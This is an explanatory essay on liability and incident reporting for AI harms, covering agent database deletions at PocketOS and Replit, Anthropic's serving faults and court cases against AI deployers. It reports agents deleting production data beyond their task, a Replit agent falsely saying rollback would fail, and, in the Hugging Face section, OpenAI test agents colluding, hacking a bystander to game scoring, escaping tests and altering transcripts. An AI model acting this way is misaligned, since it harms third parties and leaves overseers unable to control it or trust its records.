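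Restoring the service too quickly can destroy the evidence. If the clinic loads Sunday's calendar over Monday's, it may erase the record of what the assistant changed, so it should copy Monday's calendar first. It should also promptly ask for the vendor's records to be kept, because a vendor that deletes them after 30 days can't help somebody who asks later. A clinic whose vendor has agreed to store nothing has better privacy, but it has only its own logs after a failure.

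### Nine seconds at PocketOS

The database deletion at PocketOS, the car rental software company, is unusually well documented because its founder and its cloud provider, Railway, both published accounts. The coding agent came from Cursor, which makes programming tools, and ran on Anthropic's Claude.

On 24 April 2026, the agent tried to fix a login problem in a test copy of the system by deleting a volume, Railway's name for a unit of storage. It used a token, which is a kind of password for programs. PocketOS's founder, Crane, explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that he had created the token only to manage web addresses. He hadn't known it could also delete the live database.

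| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 24 April | The agent deletes the database; Crane alerts Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes |
| Saturday 25 April | PocketOS works from a three-month-old backup; Crane publishes his account more than 30 hours after the deletion |
| Sunday 26 April | Railway recovers the data |
| Tuesday 28 April | Railway publishes its own account and says it has changed the API |
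| Friday 1 May | Railway announces the change in its regular product update |

That Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system was still charging them.

*'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes Crane as saying that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, recovered the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Cooper gave the same figure, counting from when the two men connected. PocketOS still waited about two days for its data. It isn't clear why, since Crane's post quotes an early reply from Cooper on X but also complains that Cooper hadn't responded publicly.

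Railway also had a better backup than its customer, PocketOS, realised. Crane had read in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume also deleted its backups. Abdelwahab writes for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the company keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer, and that the deletion had only made the ordinary backups look unavailable. PocketOS could not see or restore from the offsite copies, so it depended entirely on Railway to recover the data from them.

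Another Railway customer had been less fortunate. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, antjanlaban (2026) reports deleting the wrong volume through the same API on 13 April. A Railway employee replied that API deletions were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on Railway's website. The thread records no recovery. The different outcomes may have had a technical reason, but Crane's post had drawn more than 6.8 million views by the end of April, and most customers can't attract that much attention.

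Crane demanded, among other things, that cloud companies publish service-level agreements for recovery. A promise to say within four hours whether recovery was possible would have helped PocketOS more than an uptime credit, since Railway's service had carried out the request exactly as it was made.

### What each company did afterwards

Railway made the change that would have done most to prevent the loss. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) says that volumes deleted through the API now stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they do when deleted on the website, and gives the agent's deletion of a production database as the reason. The change applies to every customer. The agent took nine seconds to delete the database, while 48 hours gives a person time to notice a deletion, even over most of a weekend. Railway also began delaying the deletion of backups.

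The delay protects against deleted storage, but not against an agent that fills an intact database with wrong bookings. The tokens also remain a problem. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, while Abdelwahab says narrower ones existed but the process for creating tokens led people towards the broadest. Railway promised to look at this again. Abdelwahab also recommends connecting agents through a Railway service with a fixed set of tools. The claim that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is too strong, because the agent at PocketOS did its damage with a token it found in a file, and an agent using the approved tools could do the same if it could reach such a file.

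| Company | What it controlled | What it did after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | The place where it kept the token, its project rules, any backups elsewhere | Rebuilt bookings by hand; admitted a mistake |
| Railway | What the token allowed, the speed of deletion, the offsite backups | Recovered the data; delayed deletion for all customers |
| Cursor | The agent's software and its approval settings | No known public response |
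| Anthropic | The model's weights | No known public response |

Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) noted, before the data came back, that Crane blamed Railway's design more than the agent. He also accepted part of the blame. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) quotes him as saying that PocketOS's mistake was to have a production key on its computer, but he compared the vendors' safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for and that turn out not to exist. Cooper told Leib that the cause was a "rogue customer AI" with a token that allowed everything. That description makes the agent the customer's responsibility, although Cooper also acknowledged that the API had lacked the delay.

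Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic when it published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) after the recovery, and neither company appears to have published one since. So nobody has properly explained the model's part in the deletion. Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test copy. A model's explanation of its own actions may not describe what led to them, though news reports called this one a confession. The logged request is better evidence of what the agent did. Somebody would have to put the model in the same situation many times to find out how often it takes such a step.

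PocketOS lost at least working time and customer goodwill. Crane said before the recovery that he had contacted lawyers, but none of these accounts mentions compensation from Railway, Cursor or Anthropic. PocketOS bore most of the immediate harm and could have prevented the loss by moving one file, but it could not have restored the latest data, fixed the API or changed the model.

### Cursor's replies to other customers

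Cursor's answers to similar complaints suggest how it sees its own role. In *Critical incident*, a forum thread from 2026, a user reports that the agent left the project it was working on and deleted a folder of personal documents. A Cursor employee called this a known issue. Cursor's protection for files outside the project restricts its editing tools, but not the commands an agent runs directly on the computer. macOS had an extra barrier around such commands, but Windows did not.

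The employee advised users to require approval for commands, do risky work on a separate machine and keep backups, but declined to say when Cursor would change anything. The advice is sensible, but every step is work for the customer. The barrier on macOS suggests that Cursor could do more itself, though building one for Windows may be harder.

The employee also said that commands need the user's approval by default and run automatically only if the user allows it. So either somebody at PocketOS approved the command or the settings let it run without approval, but Crane's post doesn't include that detail. A court dividing fault between PocketOS and Cursor would want to know which happened, and whether an approval box would have made it clear that the command was about to erase a live database.

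*Production Data Loss Incident Caused by Cursor Agent Shell Command* (2026) is a user's report of a worse case from 13 May. The user typed only "sync" on a live Windows server where the agent had administrator rights. The agent then ran a badly formed command that deleted about 250 gigabytes, including part of the Cursor program. The model was Cursor's Composer 2.0, so one company supplied both the agent software and the model.

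That company still needed the user's help to investigate. The user had reconstructed the events from logs left on the damaged machine. Cursor's staff asked for the conversation ID, the exact command and the approval setting, and gave an email address for the compensation request. The thread doesn't record the outcome. If the deletion had also erased the logs, the user might have had no evidence to support a claim.

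Railway's 48-hour delay protects only data on Railway, and such deletions have continued. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports a case from November 2026 in which a Claude agent erased the syllabus and a year of lecture notes.

### Replit ran almost everything

A similar deletion happened in July 2025 at Replit, which sells a coding agent and hosts what the agent builds. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a business for software founders, was using Replit to build an application when the agent wiped its live database, even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. SaaStr says the agent ignored eleven warnings in capital letters and that the application's development and live versions had shared one database without Lemkin realising it.

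The agent then told Lemkin that rolling the database back wouldn't work, but according to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data himself. TechTarget reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That would explain the wrong advice about recovery, but hardly the deletion. Someone in Lemkin's position should check the backups before relying on an agent's claim that there are none.

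Masad called the deletion unacceptable. Within days Replit had begun separating development databases from live ones, and it announced better rollback and a mode that let the agent plan without changing code. NDTV (2025) quotes his promise to refund Lemkin and investigate the incident. Replit could do most of this on its own because it controlled the agent's software, the hosting and the database. In the PocketOS case, three different companies controlled those parts.

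Replit still keeps development and live databases separate, according to its 2026 documentation. On current infrastructure, a published application automatically gets its own live database if the development database contains data. Customers with an older kind of database have to switch this on when they publish. With separate databases, an agent working in development should no longer reach live records by accident, however the model behaves. Replit gave the refund and was also the company able to make the repair, but the refund was for a customer's trouble with a subscription and was probably small compared with the cost of rebuilding part of the product.

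### Putting the old model back

OpenAI's response to a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users shows how quickly a developer can repair a closed model for everybody. The company finished releasing the update in ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. It says it could see by Sunday that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

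OpenAI had kept the old model, so it could restore the service before finding the cause of the failure. But a rollback also removes any improvements the update had made.

ChatGPT users could not refuse or reverse the update. An organisation running downloaded weights could have reloaded the previous month's file in a few minutes, but each organisation with the new weights would have had to notice the problem and do this itself. An API customer using a dated snapshot of GPT-4o would have kept the old version. For a clinic that can't watch its model closely, a fixed snapshot with a developer able to correct it is probably better than immediate updates or weights that nobody maintains.

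### Three faults at Anthropic

Central control doesn't guarantee a quick repair. On 17 September 2025, Anthropic published an account of three faults in the servers and software that ran its Claude models. The faults had made Claude's answers worse for parts of August and September.

| Fault | Began in 2025 | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | Fix released on 4 September, complete on Anthropic's own service by 16 September and on Amazon Bedrock by 18 September |
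| Corrupted output | 25 August | Some answers to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters | Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 August | Software preparing the model for Google's chips sometimes discarded the likeliest next piece of text | Anthropic reversed the change on 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5 and on 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

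At first the misrouting affected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. Anthropic then changed how it spread requests across its servers, which made the misrouting much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30 per cent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

For a clinic sending 10,000 requests a month, 0.8 per cent is 80 requests. If the fault caused wrong answers in one in ten of those, the clinic would have had eight extra errors, too few to distinguish from chance. Anthropic had enough traffic to see the pattern, but still took about a month to do so. The faults overlapped and produced different symptoms on different systems, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers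 from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported.

These faults would have confused any customer investigating alone. A clinic that reran its messages on the same named version of Claude might have got different answers even though the weights were the same. A clinic with its own servers can inspect the software that runs the model, but similar faults can arise there, and one part-time engineer would have to find them.

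Only Anthropic could make these repairs, but its customers bore most of the losses from the delay because its standard terms include no warranty of quality. Anthropic said it would run more sensitive tests, and run them continuously on the systems customers use. This should shorten the next diagnosis if the tests can detect the fault.

### Who has to be told

Customers can act on a fault only if they hear about it, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard terms promise little or no notice. Incident-reporting laws are stricter, but they mostly require reports to go to a public authority.

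| Rule | What has to happen first | Deadline | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSA's contract clause | A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | The US government as customer |
| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office; in imminent danger, an authority such as the police |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | The state |
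| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| UK data protection law | A breach that is likely to put people's rights at risk | 72 hours | The regulator, and the people affected if the risk is high |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of frontier models. The critical safety incidents it defines include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The deletion at PocketOS, Anthropic's three faults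 and the clinic's forty cancellations would not qualify. Reports of these incidents are exempt from California's public records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries, so a customer might never learn that its supplier had filed one.

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's. Its law applies to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation can be up to $1 million. That is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue, so the developer may worry more about the publicity.

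In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The voluntary code sets deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm. A provider that signs the code must also send updates while it investigates and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This suits slow diagnoses like Anthropic's, because the provider can report what it knows and explain the cause later.

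For a British clinic, the older law on personal data may matter most. It treats accidental loss or alteration of data as a breach if a security failure caused it, so if an agent erased patients' records, the clinic would probably have 72 hours to report it. An integrator or cloud company that processes the data for the clinic has to tell the clinic about a breach without undue delay. But a model's wrong answer about fasting is usually not a data breach, and the clinic's suppliers may then owe it only the notice their contracts require.

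The White House task force's demand for immediate disclosure, made on 9 October 2026, is broader than any of these laws. Stanciuc reports that it came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. The task force said that late notice and inadequate repairs "will not be tolerated". It has considerable influence over the companies, but its demand is not a statute, and companies must decide for themselves which incidents are serious enough to disclose.

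### Three months without notice in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. Information Age reported in November that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", and that the government was planning tougher rules for AI.

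The agency running the portal, unlike OpenAI, could close the weakness, check which records the agent had reached and warn the people concerned, but it first had to know about the intrusion. The weakness was still open in July, when somebody else could have found it.

Late notice also weakens the evidence. Suppose the portal kept detailed access logs for 30 days, the breach happened in mid-June and the notice came in mid-September. The logs would have been gone for two months, so the agency would have to rely on OpenAI's records to judge how much harm OpenAI's agent had done. Even an accurate assurance that the effects were minor is harder to believe when the victim can't check it.

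The reporting laws would probably not have closed this gap. An intrusion with minor effects doesn't meet California's definition, the New York law wasn't yet in force, and a report under the EU's code would have gone to Brussels. Australia's data breach law puts the duty to report mainly on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a breach it hasn't discovered. Deadlines that start at discovery also favour developers that seldom read their agents' logs, because they discover less and so have less to report. Starting the deadline when a competent developer should have noticed the incident would remove that advantage, but a regulator would then have to decide what counts as competent monitoring.

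A customer can at least ask for a notice clause before signing, but the agency couldn't because it hadn't bought the agent that entered its portal.

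## When the injured person has no contract with the supplier

When an OpenAI agent entered the Australian agency's Medicare portal, the agency had no warranty to claim under, and no liability cap limited its claim. People in that position depend on the general law. They once had little recourse against suppliers under it, because courts often held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care only to its own customers. New York's highest court broke with that rule in 1916, when it let Donald MacPherson sue Buick after a wheel on his car collapsed. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but the court held that Buick should have inspected the wheel.

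Few AI cases have got as far as MacPherson's. In American civil cases, the defendant usually starts by asking the judge to dismiss the claim. The judge then assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law could provide a remedy. A claimant who survives this stage must still prove the case.

| Case | Role of the company sued | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Deployer | Final decision for the customer |
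| Munich publishers against Google | Developer and deployer | Interim injunction; Google announced an appeal |
| *Mobley v. Workday* | Supplier of hiring software | Part of the claim survived a motion to dismiss |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Developer and deployer of an app; Google as alleged component maker | Most claims survived a motion to dismiss; then a settlement |
| California against OpenAI | Developer and deployer | Complaint filed in November 2026 |

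### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back at full price and applied in time but got no refund, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

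Moffatt took the claim to a body in British Columbia that decides small disputes. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated it as *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips in his addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

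Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page, but Rivers saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Finally, the airline argued that its tariff, the document containing its conditions, protected it. It never gave the tribunal the relevant part, so Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

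A better-prepared company could still win on that last point, because Rivers never had to decide whether such a term would work. Air Canada also told him nothing about the nature of the chatbot, and nobody asked whether a supplier should share the cost. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts. But his reasoning would help the patient whom the clinic's assistant wrongly told to eat before her operation. The clinic could not easily defend itself by pointing to a correct leaflet on its website.

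In *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) argues from the case that a company should answer for mistakes by an AI that does its writers' work, just as it answers for mistakes by the writers it employs. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing people with software that is cheaper and also frees them from liability.

### Google's summaries in Munich and Berlin

Moffatt had a ticket from the company that ran the chatbot. The publisher behind the German online shop Verlagshaus24 had no such dealings with Google over the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. In January 2026, when people typed the shop's name into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The summary for that search began with "Yes" and described dubious business practices, including subscription traps and frequent name changes. It cited a law firm's article that didn't mention the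 publisher.

The publisher's lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to the address they had used and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. On 24 February Google asked for more information. By the April hearing the summary had changed, and Google argued that there was no longer anything to forbid.

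On 28 May the Munich Regional Court I (2026) nevertheless forbade Google to repeat most of the statements and threatened a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. Google had relied on German rulings under which a search engine has to act only when somebody alerts it to an obvious violation, because it can't investigate every website it lists. The court thought the summaries were different because Google's AI had written them in its own words and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google could at least compare a summary with its sources. The court also noted that the publisher couldn't have sued the owners of the linked pages, since they had never made the false claims. If Google had to correct only obvious errors, the publisher might have had nobody to sue.

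Google also argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI. The court compared them with people who read only a newspaper's front page. A publisher can be liable for a false headline even if the article inside would correct it. The summary contained no warning that it might be unreliable, so a company that displays a clear one could try to argue that its case is different. That argument would be especially relevant to the clinic, because Anthropic's terms require customers to tell their users to check factual statements.

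Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability unusual. The ruling is also provisional. The publisher only had to make its case credible, and Security Management reported in June that Google would appeal. The court awarded no damages; German law generally requires fault for damages but not for an injunction. Because the publisher had complained, the ruling leaves some doubt about whether Google is liable for a summary before anyone complains. Google both supplied the AI and ran the search engine, so the court didn't have to decide whether the developer or the deployer was liable.

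Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of the same kind of product when it rejected a perfume company's trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI-written search results about imitations of its scents (LG Berlin II, 2026). According to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the law firm Grünecker, the court held that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites, while the search company only provides the technical framework. The firm thinks this fits better with the traditional protection of search engines. The Berlin and Munich courts plainly disagreed about whose words the summaries are. Their results are still compatible up to a point, because a trademark claim depends on whether a company used the mark in its own advertising or trade, while the Munich case was about a false accusation.

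Schneier estimates that Google could produce 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and an error rate of 10 per cent. This assumes that every search produces a summary, so the real figure must be lower. Even a hundredth of that rate would be almost 14 million wrong summaries a day, too many for people to check. A duty to investigate complaints is more practical, though an investigation comes too late for someone who loses a job in the meantime. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because one of its AI summaries falsely identified him as a sex offender, and his case may show what people harmed by such errors can recover.

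### Workday as the employers' agent

A job applicant deals mainly with the employer and may never learn whose software screened the application. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who says he has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring software. All of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

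American discrimination law is aimed mainly at employers, and Workday argued that it only supplied them with software. But the statutes also cover an employer's "agent", and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal district court for northern California, allowed Mobley's case to continue on that basis. He had alleged that employers delegated to Workday the job of rejecting applicants, which they had traditionally done themselves. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which an employer might use to sort applicants but takes no part in the decision. She rejected Mobley's other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

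That left him with *disparate impact*, a claim that an apparently neutral practice screens out a protected group more often than others. Mobley doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, so this kind of claim suits software well. In May 2025 Lin gave other applicants aged 40 and over preliminary permission to join the age claim. Workday had told her that its customers used its tools to reject 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned.

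The court did not find in either ruling that Workday's software discriminates. Mobley would have to show a difference in results and trace it to the software. Suppose the tools advanced 30 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 18 per cent of older ones. If the employers had told the software to prefer recent graduates, Workday could say that the gap came from their instructions. Mobley would need both Workday's records and the employers' settings to answer that argument.

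An employer's contract with Workday may determine which of them ultimately pays, but it can't take away an applicant's right to sue. Lin's reasoning could also apply to an integrator that screens applicants for an employer. It would be harder to apply to the developer of a general model used in the integrator's system, because the employer has not delegated any decision to that developer.

### When a chatbot app is a product

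Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. That October she sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google, in a federal court in Florida. Some of her claims were for negligence, and others were for strict product liability, which applies only if the app is a product. Character Technologies argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the US Constitution.

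In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker, because Garcia alleged that the company had contributed to the technology behind the app. A developer that supplies a model for someone else's app could face the same argument.

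Design and content will sometimes be hard to separate. If the clinic's assistant wrongly tells a patient that she may eat, the error is a false sentence, which looks like content. But an integrator could have made the assistant send a fixed text whenever patients ask about food, and the lack of that safeguard looks like a design defect. Whenever they can, lawyers for injured people will argue that a safeguard was missing.

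No jury considered the evidence. In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Conway's order therefore remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia could have proved, and other judges are free to disagree.

Florida has since made the argument against OpenAI, suing the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* lists strict liability among the claims, along with negligence, public nuisance and breach of the state's deceptive trade practices law.

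In another suit, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT harmed her by worsening her stalker's delusions and helping him plan violence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says she reported him to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account. Her claims include negligence, design defect and failure to warn. She doesn't need to have been a customer, because California has allowed bystanders to sue over defective products since 1969. If she did warn OpenAI, the company will find it harder to call the danger unforeseeable. It can still argue that the stalker's crimes, not its product, caused the harm.

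### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was also a bystander when OpenAI's agents broke into it in July 2026. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit known software weaknesses. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

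On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They apparently wanted to learn how the test was scored, because they believed the scoring system would disqualify answers reached by the wrong method. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built that check.

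The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. So Ferguson's comparison with a man who wields a hammer fits poorly, since nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack. But OpenAI may still have failed to take reasonable care. The agents had been exchanging messages for more than two days before the attack started, and a lawyer for Hugging Face would ask why nobody had noticed and stopped the test.

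The investigation would be useful evidence in court, but it has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which chose to invite them and could remove non-public information from their report. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They relied on AI agents, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Their brief did not cover how OpenAI ran its own inquiry or planned its repairs. They also acknowledge that a wish not to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders affected some of their wording.

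The agents had also tampered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, they had made the record show a different action from the one they took, though only on a small scale. Yao's method of dividing liability traces a harmful step back through the log, so it depends on the log being accurate. A court would have to compare the transcripts with records the agents could not alter, including those of Hugging Face.

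Contracts would give OpenAI little protection here because, as both developer and deployer, it had no customer to bear the loss or indemnify it. Negligence seems the most natural claim for Hugging Face. Strict product liability would be harder to use because it generally covers products that a supplier has put on the market, and OpenAI was running these agents in an internal test. One of the agents' models was for internal use only.

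### California's suit against OpenAI

State officials have more power than most victims to find out what happened. On 24 August 2026 the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information. California had opened a formal investigation that month and served its own subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

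California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes his complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents.

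One of the suit's two legal bases is California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive. To win on that point, he would have to compare what the company told the public with what it did, but he would not have to settle whether an agent can act on its own.

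The other basis is *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with something the whole public is entitled to, such as safety. Governments have used it against companies that harmed people beyond their own customers. In 2017 a California appeal court upheld a ruling that made former sellers of lead paint pay towards removing it from homes, because they had promoted the paint knowing it was dangerous. Knowledge may also matter in AI cases. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to Smalley, the complaint also alleges that the company deliberately leaves out or removes protections during experiments and ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped.

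OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It says it has published technical and independent reports, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may help it, since common practice is evidence of what reasonable care requires. But American courts have long held that a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tugs had them then.

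Bonta wants the court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the practices and restore money that people and organisations lost. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counts misleading statements instead. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 per violation.

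No court has ruled on these allegations yet. Even if California wins, Hugging Face might not get its costs back. Restitution under this law generally returns money that the defendant took from people, whereas Hugging Face would have spent money on investigators and repairs. It might have to sue separately to recover that money.

### What AB 316 leaves to prove

Under AB 316, OpenAI cannot defend against a claim for harm under California law by saying that the agents acted on their own. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot would probably fail in California for this reason alone.

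The statute does not make anyone liable, however. It expressly preserves the defendant's other defences, including evidence about cause, foreseeability and the fault of other people. A claimant in a negligence case still has to prove everything she had to prove before.

| What the clinic's patient must prove | What the clinic may still argue |
|---|---|
| The clinic owed her a duty of care | Little, since she was its patient |
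| It failed to take reasonable care | It tested the assistant and had a receptionist check cancellations |
| This caused her harm | Her condition would have worsened anyway |
| The harm was foreseeable | Nobody could have expected the assistant to cancel that kind of appointment |

A defendant is not allowed to argue that its agents decided to attack by themselves, but it can argue that the attack was unforeseeable because no careful company would have expected it. These defences are close, since the agents' autonomy may be the reason nobody expected the attack. Much will therefore depend on what the defendant knew. A company that has already seen agents escape from tests can't easily claim to be surprised by the next escape, so the public reports of incidents in 2026 weaken the foreseeability defence for every developer.

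Under AB 316, a supplier may still blame the other suppliers' conduct, but it may not argue that the software acted on its own. A company that requires arbitration for all its disputes may avoid a jury, but an injured person who never agreed to arbitrate can generally go to court.

### Who intended the intrusion

If a human employee of OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, the obvious law to use would be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking statute, which requires intent. Victims can also sue under it, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 in a year, including the cost of investigating and repairing the intrusion.

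Intent is hard to prove when software chooses the target. The closest old case is that of Robert Morris, a graduate student who released a self-copying program onto the early internet in 1988. It spread much faster than he expected and crashed computers around the country. Morris said he had not meant to cause damage. A federal appeal court upheld his conviction in 1991 because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access, and he had written the program to enter other people's computers.

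OpenAI's position is different because its staff told agents to attack test software, and nothing in the METR investigation suggests that anyone told them to enter Hugging Face. A company's intent normally comes from the people who work for it. The agents' reasoning can look like intent, since it identified what they were attacking and classed the attack as outside their task. But an agent is not a legal person, and a court would have to take a new step to treat its reasoning as the company's state of mind.

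The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* proposes looking instead at the human decision that led to the crime, which was to set a goal and deploy a system to reach it. That decision is a good reason to make the company pay, but it does not show that anyone intended the crime. Lending a car to a reckless driver can also lead to an accident, and courts would ordinarily call the lending careless. Prosecutors would have a stronger case of intent if an employee had seen the agents entering another company's computers and let them continue. Ignoring earlier warning signs, as California alleges OpenAI did, looks more like negligence or recklessness.

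A state law such as AB 316 can't fill this gap because it doesn't change what a federal statute requires. The bill from Senators Hawley and Murphy would fill it by making developers answer for missing safeguards when they should have known their agents could hack. Until Congress passes such a law, the federal hacking statute also rules out civil claims for the negligent design of software. If Hugging Face's complaint is that OpenAI built and tested its agents carelessly, it would do better to sue for negligence under state law, where it would not have to prove that anyone meant to break in.

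## Whether being answerable has changed how AI systems behave

If Hugging Face won damages from OpenAI, OpenAI would have to pay for the investigators and the repairs, but it wouldn't have to train or test its next model any differently. Sceptics of liability think companies normally pay without changing what they do, because they can treat payments for harm as a running cost.

Suppose a chatbot company makes $40 million a year from a feature that sometimes hurts people. Its lawyers expect $5 million a year in claims, which is less than the harm because many injured people never sue. Making the feature safe would drive away users worth $15 million a year, so the company pays the claims. If claims vary too much from year to year, it can buy insurance for a fixed premium of perhaps $6 million. Liability caps in its contracts reduce what it owes to injured business customers, and confidential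 settlements keep the evidence from becoming public.

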